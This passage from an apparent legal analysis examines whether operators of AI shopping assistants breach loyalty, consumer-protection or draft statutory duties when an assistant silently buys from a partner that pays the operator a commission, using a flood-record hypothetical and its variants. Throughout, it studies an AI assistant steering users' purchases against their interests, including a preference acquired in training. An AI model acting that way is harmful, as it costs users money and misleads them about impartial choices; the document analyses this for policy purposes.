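Many American states let a real estate agent represent both the buyer and the seller if both agree to it. Owens and Law, who want AI companies to owe the duties of human agents, use real estate as an example, but they write that an agent cannot represent both the seller, who wants a high price, and the buyer, who wants a low one.

In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a salesman representing the sellers of a house still owed the buyer the same duty as his firm to find out and disclose facts that affected the property's value. The buyer had paid $12.25 million for the Malibu house through another Coldwell Banker salesperson. The sellers' salesman had advertised about 15,000 square feet of living space, although the building permit described a much smaller house. State law made the firm a fiduciary for both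 the buyer and the sellers, and it could not avoid the duty by assigning them different salespeople. An operator would have similar difficulty avoiding a duty to users by arguing that its advertising department signed the partner while another team built the assistant.

Dual representation also limits how far an agent can serve the buyer. Under California law, an agent who represents both sides may not tell the buyer that the seller would accept a lower price unless the seller permits it. The flood-record operator could not use this reduced duty as an excuse, because the user never agreed to let it represent the partner too.

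The law on estate agents also offers a practical answer for an operator whose users want the same house. Reed and colleagues cite *Kelly v Cooper*, in which a British court for overseas appeals held that an estate agent could act for owners of competing properties and keep each owner's information confidential. People know that estate agents work for several sellers at once, just as users know that an assistant has other users, so a court could allow this conflict without allowing hidden payments from sellers.

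Who pays an estate agent has never determined whom the agent represents. American sellers traditionally funded the pay of both their own agent and the buyer's agent. In a 2024 legal settlement, the National Association of Realtors, the main trade body, agreed to new rules for agents who use its members' property listings. A buyer's agent must now agree on pay in writing before showing a home, and may not accept more than that amount from any source. If an AI assistant's user signed a similar agreement allowing a commission of up to 50 cents, the flood-record operator would breach it by taking $1, whether or not it owed the user loyalty.

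Congress set a stricter rule for referrals in home purchases. Section 8 of the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 forbids paying or accepting anything of value for referring business connected with completing a home purchase that involves an ordinary mortgage, even if the payment is disclosed. A customer can recover three times the charge for the service. The law still permits payment for work actually done. It also lets a company refer customers to a business it partly owns and keep its share of the profits, if it discloses the link and does not require customers to use that business.

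The Act therefore treats ownership ties more leniently than commissions. It probably would not cover the flood-record user, who was only thinking of buying a house and ordered the record privately. If a mortgage lender had required the same record to complete the purchase, a $1 referral fee would be much more likely to break the law.

Courts disagree about whether someone who paid a fair price can sue under this ban. In *Edwards v. First American* (2010), a title insurer paid $2 million for a stake in an agency that then sent it customers. State law required all title insurers to charge the same price, but a federal appeals court in California let a home buyer sue. In *Baehr v. Creig Northrop Team* (2020), another federal appeals court ruled that buyers could not sue because they could not show that a referral arrangement had cost them money. A user in Variant A would face the same problem.

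A further federal rule bars mortgage brokers from steering a borrower to a loan because it pays the broker more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. A broker can satisfy the rule by showing options from several lenders, including the loan with the lowest interest rate and the one with the lowest fees. This closely resembles Variant C, in which the assistant shows all three sources and their prices. The rule also bars a broker paid by the borrower from taking money from the lender on the same loan.

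### Where the flood-record operator fits

| Intermediary | Acts for | Main source of pay | What the customer can see | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer | Itself, and the lender when presenting the loan | Lender's commission | That the dealer is selling a car | No duty of loyalty; a statute on unfair credit |
| Schwab's automated adviser | Client | Affiliated bank's profit on cash | The cash, but not its likely cost | Statute, as courts have read it |
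| Stockbroker | Customer, when recommending | Commission on each trade | Disclosed conflicts | SEC rule |
| Estate agent for both sides | Buyer and seller | Traditionally the seller | That the agent has two clients | Courts and state statutes |
| Mortgage broker | Depends on the agreement | Borrower or lender | Loan options and required disclosures | Statute and federal rules |
| Flood-record operator | User, as far as the user can tell | Partner's commission | The record, but not the alternatives | Undecided |

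The user in the flood-record case sees less than any of these customers. That favours a strict rule, but the analogies give different results when the facts change.

| Rule applied by analogy | Basic case | Variant A: only the partner's record is complete | Variant C: the user sees everything and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealers | No disloyalty | No disloyalty | No disloyalty |
| Investment advisers | Breach | Breach | No breach |
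| Stockbrokers | Breach | Breach, because the $1 was hidden | No breach |
| Steering by mortgage brokers | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Referral payments | Breach | Breach | Probably a breach unless the display is neutral |

The mortgage steering rule, the adviser's duty and the referral ban differ most when a paid recommendation also suits the customer. The mortgage steering rule allows the commission if the product was suitable. The adviser's duty and the referral ban apply to the payment itself, even if the product was suitable. For an AI assistant, a rule about payments would be easier to enforce than one about suitability, because an inspector could read the operator's contract with the company paying it.

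The car-dealer ruling is the most recent decision from a high court and the least favourable to users, but it fits an independent operator least well. The court relied on the dealer being visibly a seller, and on British regulations that had never treated car dealers as fiduciaries. No comparable rules for hosted assistants assume that their operators may put their own interests first.

Schwab is the better match on the facts, but Congress had already regulated investment advisers, so a court dealing with a flood record would have to find the duty elsewhere. ZwillGen suggests borrowing the test in ERISA, the American statute on workplace pensions, which makes anyone with discretion over a plan's money a fiduciary to that extent, even without a direct relationship with each member. By that test, the flood-record operator would owe the user loyalty over the $10, because its assistant decided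 where to spend it.

ZwillGen would extend the same reasoning to the developer of software that makes decisions about money. That is harder to justify in Variant D, because although the developer influenced every later purchase through training, the operator gave the assistant access to the user's wallet and could have revoked that access.

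## What consumer-protection law says about paid and self-preferring recommendations

Consumer-protection rules against misleading and unfair conduct apply even to ordinary sellers, who owe their customers no loyalty. The flood-record operator would therefore have to obey them even if a court decided that it was neither the user's agent nor a fiduciary.

The main American rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Consumers cannot sue under the Act themselves, but every state has a similar law, and most of those laws let consumers sue.

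### Deception by silence

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to show that anyone actually fell for the claim, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough.

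An operator that advertised "we compare every source and choose the best value for you" would clearly risk a deception claim if its assistant favoured sources that earned it money, because the FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. The flood-record assistant made no such claim. In the British car-loan cases, a dealer's promise to find the best deal did not commit it to putting customers first. An operator accused of deception could not rely on that reasoning, because its promise would only have to be false.

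A slogan such as "your personal shopping agent" is harder to judge. The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But when a company sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the defence that this was mere exaggeration, because the company's other claims encouraged buyers to believe the antenna was superior.

If the operator promised nothing, an accusation of deception would rest on what it left out. The FTC considers an omission deceptive when it leaves people with a reasonable but false expectation, not just because consumers would benefit from the missing information. The case therefore depends on what users expect of an assistant.

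The FTC has not always required evidence of what consumers assume before treating a failure to disclose as deceptive. In the 1970s it dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its lawyers had no evidence that buyers assumed Alaska's native people had made them by hand. But it required no such evidence for search engines. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) states that people ordinarily expect search results to reflect relevance and impartial criteria, so a search engine that doesn't clearly disclose paid results is deceiving them.

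The search engine is the better comparison because the flood-record assistant also searched for sources on request. The operator could reply that people have used search engines for decades but assistants that make purchases for only a year or two, so they may not yet have settled expectations of these assistants. A survey of what the operator's users expect would help the FTC answer this argument.

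Materiality is easier to show in the basic case than in Variant A. The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing, and both exist if consumers would have chosen differently without the deception. The FTC also presumes that information about cost is material, and in the basic case few users would spend $5 after learning that an equally good record was free. In Variant A, only the partner's record was complete, so most users would have bought it anyway.

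The FTC is also cautious about bringing deception cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because their sellers depend on repeat customers and have little reason to mislead them. A flood record is cheap, but users cannot easily evaluate the assistant's choice of source, so the operator does not risk losing customers by misleading them.

### Unfairness without a false impression

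According to PolicyRisk's summary in *Title 15, §45*, the Act lets the FTC call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that harm, and the benefits do not outweigh it.

A loss of $5 per user can qualify as substantial injury because the FTC adds up small losses. Orkin, a pest-control company, raised the annual fees of about 207,000 customers whose contracts had promised a fixed rate, and collected more than $7 million. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of unfairness in *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), although the average customer had lost less than $40. At $5 each, a million flood-record purchases would cost users $5 million.

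Users could have avoided the loss by searching for the free record themselves, but had no reason to suspect they needed to. The FTC's rule on home insulation addressed a similar problem, in which buyers could not compare products because manufacturers had no standard way of measuring how well insulation worked. The rule required sellers to publish a comparable figure. The FTC based that general requirement on unfairness, which shows that it can require disclosure even where silence would not be deceptive.

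Over a million purchases, users lose $5 million, of which the operator receives $1 million and the partner keeps $4 million. The operator would probably argue that commissions pay for a free assistant, but even if it spent the whole $1 million on a better service for users, they would still be $4 million worse off.

| | Deceptive? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Probably, if users expect an impartial choice | Probably |
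| Variant A: only the partner's record is complete | Probably not | No, because users lose nothing |
| Variant B: the terms mention the tie | Probably, for the same reason as the basic case | Probably |
| Variant C: the user sees everything and chooses | No | No |
| Variant D: the preference arose in training | Yes, if the operator promised an impartial choice; otherwise uncertain | Probably, if the operator could correct it at reasonable cost |

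The terms of service give the operator in Variant B little protection because the FTC has often found that fine print and standard disclaimers do not correct a misleading impression.

Neither test requires bad intentions, which matters most in Variant D. The unfairness test suits accidental preferences particularly well because it compares harms with benefits, regardless of why the assistant chose the partner. The FTC would have to weigh the expense of retraining a model, and the possible damage to its other abilities, against users' losses.

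An audit may show that a tie increased the partner's sales without showing which purchases it caused. That would be a problem for an individual user, but the FTC needs to show only that a practice is likely to mislead or harm consumers, so the overall increase could be enough.

### Is an assistant's choice an endorsement?

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions or findings of someone other than the advertiser. FTC staff explain that an endorser's connection to the seller should be disclosed if it would affect how people evaluate the endorsement. The Guides are not regulations, but the FTC may investigate companies that ignore them.

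If the flood-record assistant had said, "The partner database is your best source," that would probably be an endorsement. An endorser can be an institution, so software's lack of opinions doesn't matter as long as users think the recommendation reflects the operator's findings. The Guides treat a customer's favourable review of dog food as an endorsement if the customer received the food through a marketing programme, which weakens the objection that an answer to a user's question is not a promotional message. A contract that pays $1 per sale is also a closer connection than a free bag of dog food.

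A silent purchase fits the definition less well. The flood-record user saw nothing until the assistant had spent the money, so no message could have influenced the purchase. The message need not be in words under the Guides. In one of their examples, a game developer pays a student to play its new game in a live video, and the student's apparent enjoyment counts as an implicit recommendation. But those viewers see the student play before they decide whether to buy the game. A receipt naming the partner might influence the flood-record user's next purchase, but that would be a weak basis for a case.

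The Guides therefore work better for an assistant that recommends products than for one that buys them. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the Guides should apply to AI agents in theory, but are unsure whether regulators will enforce them when software acts without the consumer's direct involvement.

Where the Guides apply, a disclosure must be difficult to miss, and in an interactive medium it must be unavoidable. An influencer who discloses a sponsor only on a profile page or behind a link labelled "more" fails that standard. The terms of service in Variant B are harder to find than either. The "Sponsored" link that about half of Tang and colleagues' participants failed to notice would probably fail as well. An assistant that makes a recommendation aloud should also disclose the payment aloud.

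The partner could also be liable, because the FTC holds advertisers responsible for failing to disclose unexpected connections with their endorsers. It expects advertisers to tell endorsers what to disclose, monitor them and correct failures, so a database that paid operators $1 per sale could not assume that they would tell users about the payment.

### Two comparison sites that sold their rankings

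The American website LendEDU compared student loans, credit cards and other financial products. It described its ratings as objective and unbiased, but companies that paid more received higher ratings and better positions, according to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020). LendEDU also added companies to its tables or removed them depending on payment. Its employees and their friends, relatives or associates wrote 90% of 126 reviews of LendEDU on Trustpilot.

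After learning of the investigation, LendEDU added a notice suggesting that payments might affect its ratings. The FTC considered the notice inadequate, as Mon reports in *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews* (2020). LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000, and the settlement became final in May 2020. The order bars LendEDU from misrepresenting how payment affects its content and requires it to disclose that influence, but does not bar it from selling positions in its rankings.

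Trivago, a hotel comparison site, advertised on Australian television that it would help people find a low price. For each hotel, it displayed one booking site's offer most prominently, and the algorithm that chose this offer gave great weight to the fee each booking site paid per click. In 66.8% of listings, the most prominent offer was not the cheapest. Australia's consumer regulator sued, and in *ACCC v Trivago* (2020) the Federal Court of Australia ruled that Trivago had misled consumers.

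In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. The evidence showed that Trivago had earned about A$58 million from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and that travellers had overpaid by about A$38 million. The penalty was smaller than Trivago's revenue from those clicks, and it went to the government instead of the travellers.

Trivago is the closer match for an AI assistant because most of its influence came from choosing one offer to put first. An assistant that makes the purchase itself goes further by leaving out the other offers. The case also shows that a court can examine a ranking system in detail, since experts on both sides analysed the algorithm. A language model would be harder to analyse because it has no line of code that assigns a weight to the partner's $1, so the court would have to rely more on the operator's instructions and on experiments.

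Both companies had made false claims about their rankings. Neither case decides what happens when an operator says nothing and lets users assume its assistant is impartial.

### Abusive steering in consumer finance

American law on financial products comes closer to requiring loyalty. Congress prohibited "abusive" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, and tasked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) with enforcement. A practice can be abusive if a company takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in the consumer's interests.

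The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) applied this rule to websites, apps and chatbots that help people compare financial products. It concluded that a company could break the law by steering consumers towards products that paid it more, or towards its own products. One of its examples is a tool that asks for a person's preferences, perhaps through a chatbot, and then presents a product as a "match" because the provider paid.

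The CFPB thought that users could reasonably rely on a tool because of its role, such as helping people choose, as well as because of what the company says. Claims of expertise, a promise to find the "right" offer, or evidence that users did not realise money affected the results could all help show that reliance was reasonable. Marks would use similar facts to find a fiduciary relationship, but the CFPB did not have to prove that one existed.

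The CFPB also did not have to prove substantial injury, although evidence of harm would strengthen a case. Suppose the flood-record user asks the same assistant to find a mortgage, and it always picks the lender that pays the operator most. The CFPB could object even if that lender's mortgage suited the user. It was less concerned about companies that accept payments from providers but ignore those payments when deciding what to show. An operator in Variant D's position might try to use that exception, since nobody told its assistant to consider the money.

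The circular no longer represents the CFPB's policy. On May 12, 2025, the agency withdrew it and 66 other guidance documents pending a review. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumers' lawyers and has an interest in preserving the guidance, points out that the CFPB criticised none of the documents individually and that the underlying statutes remain in force (NCLC, 2025). The circular never imposed legal requirements of its own, and state attorneys general can still enforce the statutory ban on abusive practices.

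The ban covers only consumer financial products and services, so it would not protect someone buying a flood record. The operator of an assistant that recommends loans, savings accounts or credit cards faces more legal risk from the same kind of payment.

### When airlines owned the flight listings

An earlier American rule dealt with bias by restricting the ranking itself. In the early 1980s, travel agents found flights through airline-owned computer reservation systems, including American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. Both systems gave their owners' flights favourable positions. Agents tended to book from the first screen, so a flight's position affected its sales.

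In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, prohibited airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights in their main displays. The Board relied on its power to stop unfair and deceptive practices and unfair competition, a power Congress had modelled on the FTC's. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in *United Air Lines v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1985).

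An owner could still choose the other ranking criteria, as long as it applied them to every airline, so it could give extra weight to something its own flights did well. An AI assistant's operator could do the same by replacing "prefer our partner" with "prefer the fastest server" if its partner's server was the fastest. A ban on using names would not prevent this, though an audit comparing what users paid might detect it.

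The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, let the rules expire in 2004. By then American airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems, and the internet had given travellers and airlines other ways to reach each other. In 2016 the department adopted a milder rule against undisclosed bias in flight displays.

The original reason for the ban applies to a company such as Amazon, which owns both a shop and the assistant that recommends products from it. It applies less directly to the flood-record operator, which owns no database. Competition may protect assistant users less than it protected travel agents, who used these systems every day and could compare what different ones showed. Someone who buys a single flood record has little chance of noticing a bias and switching to another assistant.

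### Paid ranking, advertising and self-preferencing in the EU

The European Union has separate rules for payments from sellers and for a company's preference for its own products.

| Rule | Who must follow it | If an independent partner pays | If the operator owns the favoured database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with consumers | It must disclose payment for a higher ranking in search results | No specific ranking ban, but general rules on misleading omissions apply |
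| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms | They must label advertisements and identify who is behind them | Probably does not apply, because nobody pays for the promotion |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers | The self-preferencing ban does not apply | Forbids ranking the gatekeeper's own product more favourably |

Since May 2022 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited businesses from returning search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. This practice is on a list of conduct that is always illegal, so regulators do not have to prove that it affected anyone's decision. Businesses must also disclose indirect payments, such as a higher commission in exchange for a better position.

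The rule has no minimum company size, so it could apply to any consumer assistant available in the EU. It would fit the flood-record operator well if the assistant had displayed all three databases with the partner's first. A silent purchase less clearly involves "search results", because the user never received any. A regulator could instead argue that the operator left out information an average consumer needs, but would then have to show that the omission was likely to affect a decision. In Variant D the operator could also argue that the $1 was an ordinary commission, not payment for a higher ranking, because the preference came from training.

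Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and to show users on whose behalf each one appears and why they are seeing it. The advertisements that assistants receive from outside tools rarely include all this information. In the tool census by Pouryousef and colleagues, 30% of advertisements named the advertiser and 5.5% explained why the tool had selected them. Article 26 may not apply to the tools' owners, because an "online platform" is a service that stores users' information and distributes it to the public. An assistant that converses with users privately does not obviously meet that definition either.

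A service can also fall under the Act as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. The Commission can designate a search engine as very large once it reaches 45 million. Designation would require OpenAI to keep a public archive of the advertisements it displays and to assess wider risks. Designation alone would not bring ChatGPT under Article 26, which applies to platforms.

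The Digital Markets Act covers fewer companies but restricts an assistant's choices more. Its definition of ranking includes results from virtual assistants, even when they present only one. A gatekeeper therefore could not avoid the ban on favouring its own products merely because its assistant names a single product.

The main limit is that the rules cover only services the Commission has designated. Its first designations, in 2023 and 2024, covered seven companies, including Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet and Microsoft. OpenAI was not among them, and none of the designated services was a virtual assistant. Some assistants may still be covered as part of another service. Amazon's marketplace is designated, so a shopping assistant inside Amazon's European store would probably have to follow the ranking rules that apply to the store, though a separate Amazon assistant might not.

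The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design and other gaps in online consumer law. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so the Act does not yet impose duties on operators.

### Enforcement against AI companies

The FTC has used section 5 against companies that sell AI products, but mainly over their marketing claims. Genasci Smith and colleagues give three examples from 2024. DoNotPay exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do, Ascend Ecom made false claims about AI tools for earning money, and Ecommerce Empire Builders failed to deliver the income it had promised. None of these cases concerned an assistant that steered its users' purchases.

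In August 2026, the same researchers wrote that it was unclear which practices by AI agents the FTC would treat as unfair, but that its recent cases might indicate how it would respond to self-preferencing. In those cases, the FTC used its unfairness power against manipulative website designs and against apps that collected and disclosed people's data. Both involved harm that users could not easily see or avoid, as the flood-record case does. But an investigator can see a website's design by visiting the site, and would need the operator's instructions, contracts and test results to show that an assistant had steered anyone.

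### What loyalty would add

Consumer-protection law and the strict reading of loyalty differ most in Variant A. The user has little to complain about under the law, but the strict reading still requires the operator to give up the $1.

A duty of loyalty would also restrict what an operator can do after disclosing a conflict of interest. LendEDU could go on selling positions in its rankings as long as it told readers, but a fiduciary would also need the user's informed consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also go beyond disclosure, by forbidding companies to steer users towards their own products or partners where this materially undermines users' interests, for example when a travel assistant books an affiliated hotel even though cheaper hotels have better reviews.

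Consumer-protection law also leaves a gap when an assistant buys something without showing the user the options. The Endorsement Guides apply only when a message reaches the consumer, and the EU's ranking rules mostly depend on the consumer seeing results. A duty of loyalty applies to the assistant's choice itself, so an operator could not escape it by showing the user less.

The duty would cover information as well as money. An operator could learn from its users' purchases which databases were gaining customers and use that knowledge to launch a rival product. Genasci Smith and colleagues would treat this as disloyal unless users had agreed to it, even if users lost nothing and the operator had never promised not to do it. Similarly, a lawyer may not trade shares on a client's information.

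A duty of loyalty would give users their own claim to the operator's profit. The FTC can order a company to stop, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the US Supreme Court took away its quickest way to recover consumers' money. None of Trivago's penalty went to travellers. But few people will discover a hidden commission or sue over $5, and Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce loyalty.

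If an operator promises loyalty in its advertising, breaking that promise can violate consumer-protection law. For example, if it told users that it never accepts payment for choosing a source and then took the partner's $1, the FTC could pursue the false promise without deciding whether the operator was a fiduciary.

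## Proposals to impose loyalty by statute

Judges may be unwilling to find a duty of loyalty in agency law, but a legislature could impose one. One American attempt is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls it one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer AI agents.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The bill's official record lists no other sponsor. It went to the Senate's commerce committee and is pending there, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it.

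The clauses quoted below come from the draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* that Senator Warner's office published, so details may differ in the introduced bill. Both versions have 25 pages, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill matches the draft's main provisions.

### Which assistants the bill covers

The bill is mainly about competition. It would let people choose an outside company's AI agent to shop, post or change settings for them on a large online platform. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It would have to give these agents access on fair terms. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), Senator Warner's office warns that dominant platforms could otherwise shut out rivals or steer users towards their own products. In return for access, the agents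 would owe duties to their users.

The bill defines a covered AI agent, or "custodial user agent", as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform's provider on the user's behalf. The agent's "provider" is the company that operates or offers it, which is the operator in the flood-record case.

The partner database almost certainly has fewer than 50 million customers, so an assistant that bought only from such sellers would fall outside the bill. The bill might still cover the flood-record purchase if the wallet belonged to a payment company large enough to count as a platform, since the bill includes personal finance services, or if the user had also authorised the assistant to shop on Amazon. The duties apply to the way a custodial user agent manages a user's "electronic commerce decisions", with no mention of the seller's size, so on a literal reading they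 would then apply to purchases from the small database too.

The operator would reply that its software is a custodial user agent only while it deals with a large platform. The bill's structure partly supports that reply, because operators have to register only if they want access to a platform's interface. Congress could settle the point by covering any assistant that spends a user's money.

A platform's own assistant is another uncertain case. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) reads the draft as requiring Amazon to ensure that Alexa serves the customer who chooses it. The draft supports this reading indirectly, by letting the FTC write special terms for platforms' own AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not address AI agents that control a user's browser and visit a platform as if they were the user.

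### Three prohibitions

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a summary from Senator Warner's office, promises that AI agents will "act with a duty of loyalty to their user". The draft itself contains neither the word "loyalty" nor the word "fiduciary". A court might therefore hesitate to read the traditional conflict and profit rules into it, and would start from three prohibitions. A custodial user agent may not manage a user's purchases, accounts or other online dealings in any way that:

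1. "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user";
2. will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm; or
3. is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

The first prohibition has a drafting problem because the custodial user agent is software, which cannot benefit from a commission. In the flood-record case the $1 goes to the operator, which could argue that the prohibition does not cover its gains. A court would probably reject this, because the clause would then forbid almost nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as a ban on self-dealing that in effect binds providers too.

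The wording may come from an earlier bill. In 2025 Warner and two other senators introduced the ACCESS Act (*To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs*, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill on online communications. Congress Docket's summary of the bill (*A bill to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs*) describes its "custodial third-party agent" as an entity, which can profit. If the drafters adapted the older language and then redefined the agent as software, the gap is an accident. Adding "or its provider" would close it.

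The second prohibition avoids the problem in the basic flood-record case because it does not depend on who gained. Anyone who instructed an assistant to prefer a $5 record could foresee that users would lose money when an equally good record was free.

The third prohibition protects users' expectations. An operator could not lower these through its terms of service, because the draft disregards any term inconsistent with the duties. But the protection would still weaken if hidden commissions became common enough for users to expect them.

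A custodial user agent must also act with the skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It may pass the user's authority to another company's AI system only if the user specifically agrees, and the other system must then owe the same duties. An operator that rents a model running on a developer's servers may be passing on authority in this sense. If so, the bill would extend some responsibility to a developer the user never dealt with.

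### Records, waivers and certification

Custodial user agents would have to keep real-time logs of what they did for a user and provide them on request. For the flood-record purchase, the log would show a $5 payment to the partner, which is already on the receipt. The clause covers actions the assistant took, so it might not cover the free record the assistant passed over, and it would not cover the operator's contract with the partner. No other clause requires the operator to disclose commissions.

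The ban on waivers is unusually strict. A user could not waive the duties by contract, by accepting terms of service or through "any form of user consent". The operator in Variant B therefore could not rely on its terms, even though they mention the tie. The ban also causes difficulty in Variant C, where the user chooses the partner after seeing all three sources and the $1, because traditional fiduciary law would accept that informed choice.

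The draft could still allow the purchase on a different ground. The user in Variant C directed the assistant to buy from the partner, and a user who values the partner's customer support has arguably suffered no detriment. But an operator worried about the $5 loss might remove the partner from the screen. A standing permission to spend up to $1 more with partners is even harder to classify, because it is both a direction and advance consent. Congress could fix this by stating that an informed choice about a particular purchase is a direction rather than a waiver.

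Operators would register with the FTC, which could let them register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC could also recognise independent bodies to certify AI agents and reassess them periodically. Certification would create a presumption of compliance that the FTC could rebut with evidence. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single operator or platform, but it could get a third from each of three operators, which would give it some reason to avoid failing their agents.

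The draft directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to find or develop technical standards for proving an AI agent's identity and authority, but Genasci Smith and colleagues also point out that nothing obliges operators to adopt them. The researchers would make adoption a condition of registration.

### FTC enforcement without lawsuits by users

The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It could then ask a court for refunds to consumers, and for penalties if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule. That would restore much of the power that the FTC lost in *AMG* to recover money. The FTC would also have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. It could remove an operator from the register, which would cut off the operator's access to large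 platforms.

The operator is responsible for its assistant's conduct. It must take reasonable measures to keep the assistant compliant, and the FTC can attribute a "pattern or practice" of violations to the operator. A million purchases under the same instruction would be a pattern, unlike a single mistaken purchase.

The draft gives users no right to sue under the Act, so they could only complain to the FTC. Another bill in Warner's package creates such a right for survivors of child sexual abuse whose likenesses are used in AI-generated images, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The contrast suggests that the omission was deliberate.

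Users would keep their claims under state law, because the bill overrides only state laws inconsistent with it. A flood-record user could still argue that the operator was an agent or fiduciary, or bring a claim under a state consumer-protection statute, citing the federal violation as evidence of unfairness.

Assuming that the bill covers the assistant, it would probably apply as follows.

| Case | Violation? | Main reason |
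|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Yes | The $5 loss was foreseeable |
| Variant A: only the partner's record is complete | Probably not | The user loses nothing, and the bill does not require disclosure of the $1 |
| Variant B: the terms mention the tie | Yes | Terms cannot waive the duties |
| Variant C: the user sees everything and chooses | Probably not | The user directed the purchase |
| Variant D: the preference arose in training | Probably, but less certain | Depends on whether the operator's gain counts or it could have foreseen the harm |

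The drafting problem in the first prohibition matters most in Variant D. If the operator's gain counts, the purchase breaks that prohibition even if the loss was unforeseeable. If only the software's gain counts, the FTC must show that the loss was foreseeable, perhaps because ordinary testing would have revealed the preference.

Variant A shows that the bill adopts the looser reading of loyalty, since the operator could keep its hidden $1.

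### Stanford's four duties

Genasci Smith and colleagues, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, propose four duties for operators. The first would require them to disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and similar ties. The other three would limit steering, the use of data and high-stakes actions without consent.

| | Draft AI AGENT Act | Stanford proposal |
|---|---|---|
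| Who owes the duty | The AI agent, with its provider responsible | Developers and deployers |
| When it applies | The AI agent is authorised to deal with a large platform | The AI agent uses authority a user delegated |
| Where it would start | Large online platforms | Regulated fields such as health and finance |
| Commercial ties | No specific disclosure duty | Disclosure of any that could influence choices |
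| Steering | No benefit at the user's expense | None that materially undermines the user's interests |
| User data | No advertising or other secondary commercial use | Other uses allowed with informed consent |
| Consent to actions | No general approval step | Required for some high-stakes actions |

The Stanford researchers limit the duty to the task a user delegates and, like ZwillGen, model it on ERISA. The duty would cover the purchase of a flood record, but not every conversation with the same user. A chatbot that only recommended the partner would probably not owe it, because the chatbot would have no authority to act.

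Starting with health and finance has a practical advantage because doctors and financial advisers already work under similar duties, even when their employers have shareholders. But it would leave out the flood record at first. Congress could cover ordinary shopping by combining the Stanford proposal's disclosure duty with the bill's FTC enforcement. The operator in Variant A would then have to disclose its $1 but could keep it.

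### Other proposals

Other proposals in Congress address related problems. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care would not by itself forbid a hidden commission, and the override might remove state laws that did. Bill Sponsor's page on *Senate Bill 3570* (2025) describes a bill to set duties for online services over the data they collect from users. Like Balkin's original proposal, it concerns information and would not obviously cover an assistant's choice of seller. A House Democrat's draft, reported in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

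State laws have mostly targeted narrow uses of AI, such as deepfakes and political advertising, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with one focused on transparency. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories based on their intended use. The Stanford researchers argue that such categories can miss an AI agent that picks a product because its operator earns a commission, since the harm occurs in an ordinary purchase and the consumer cannot see it.

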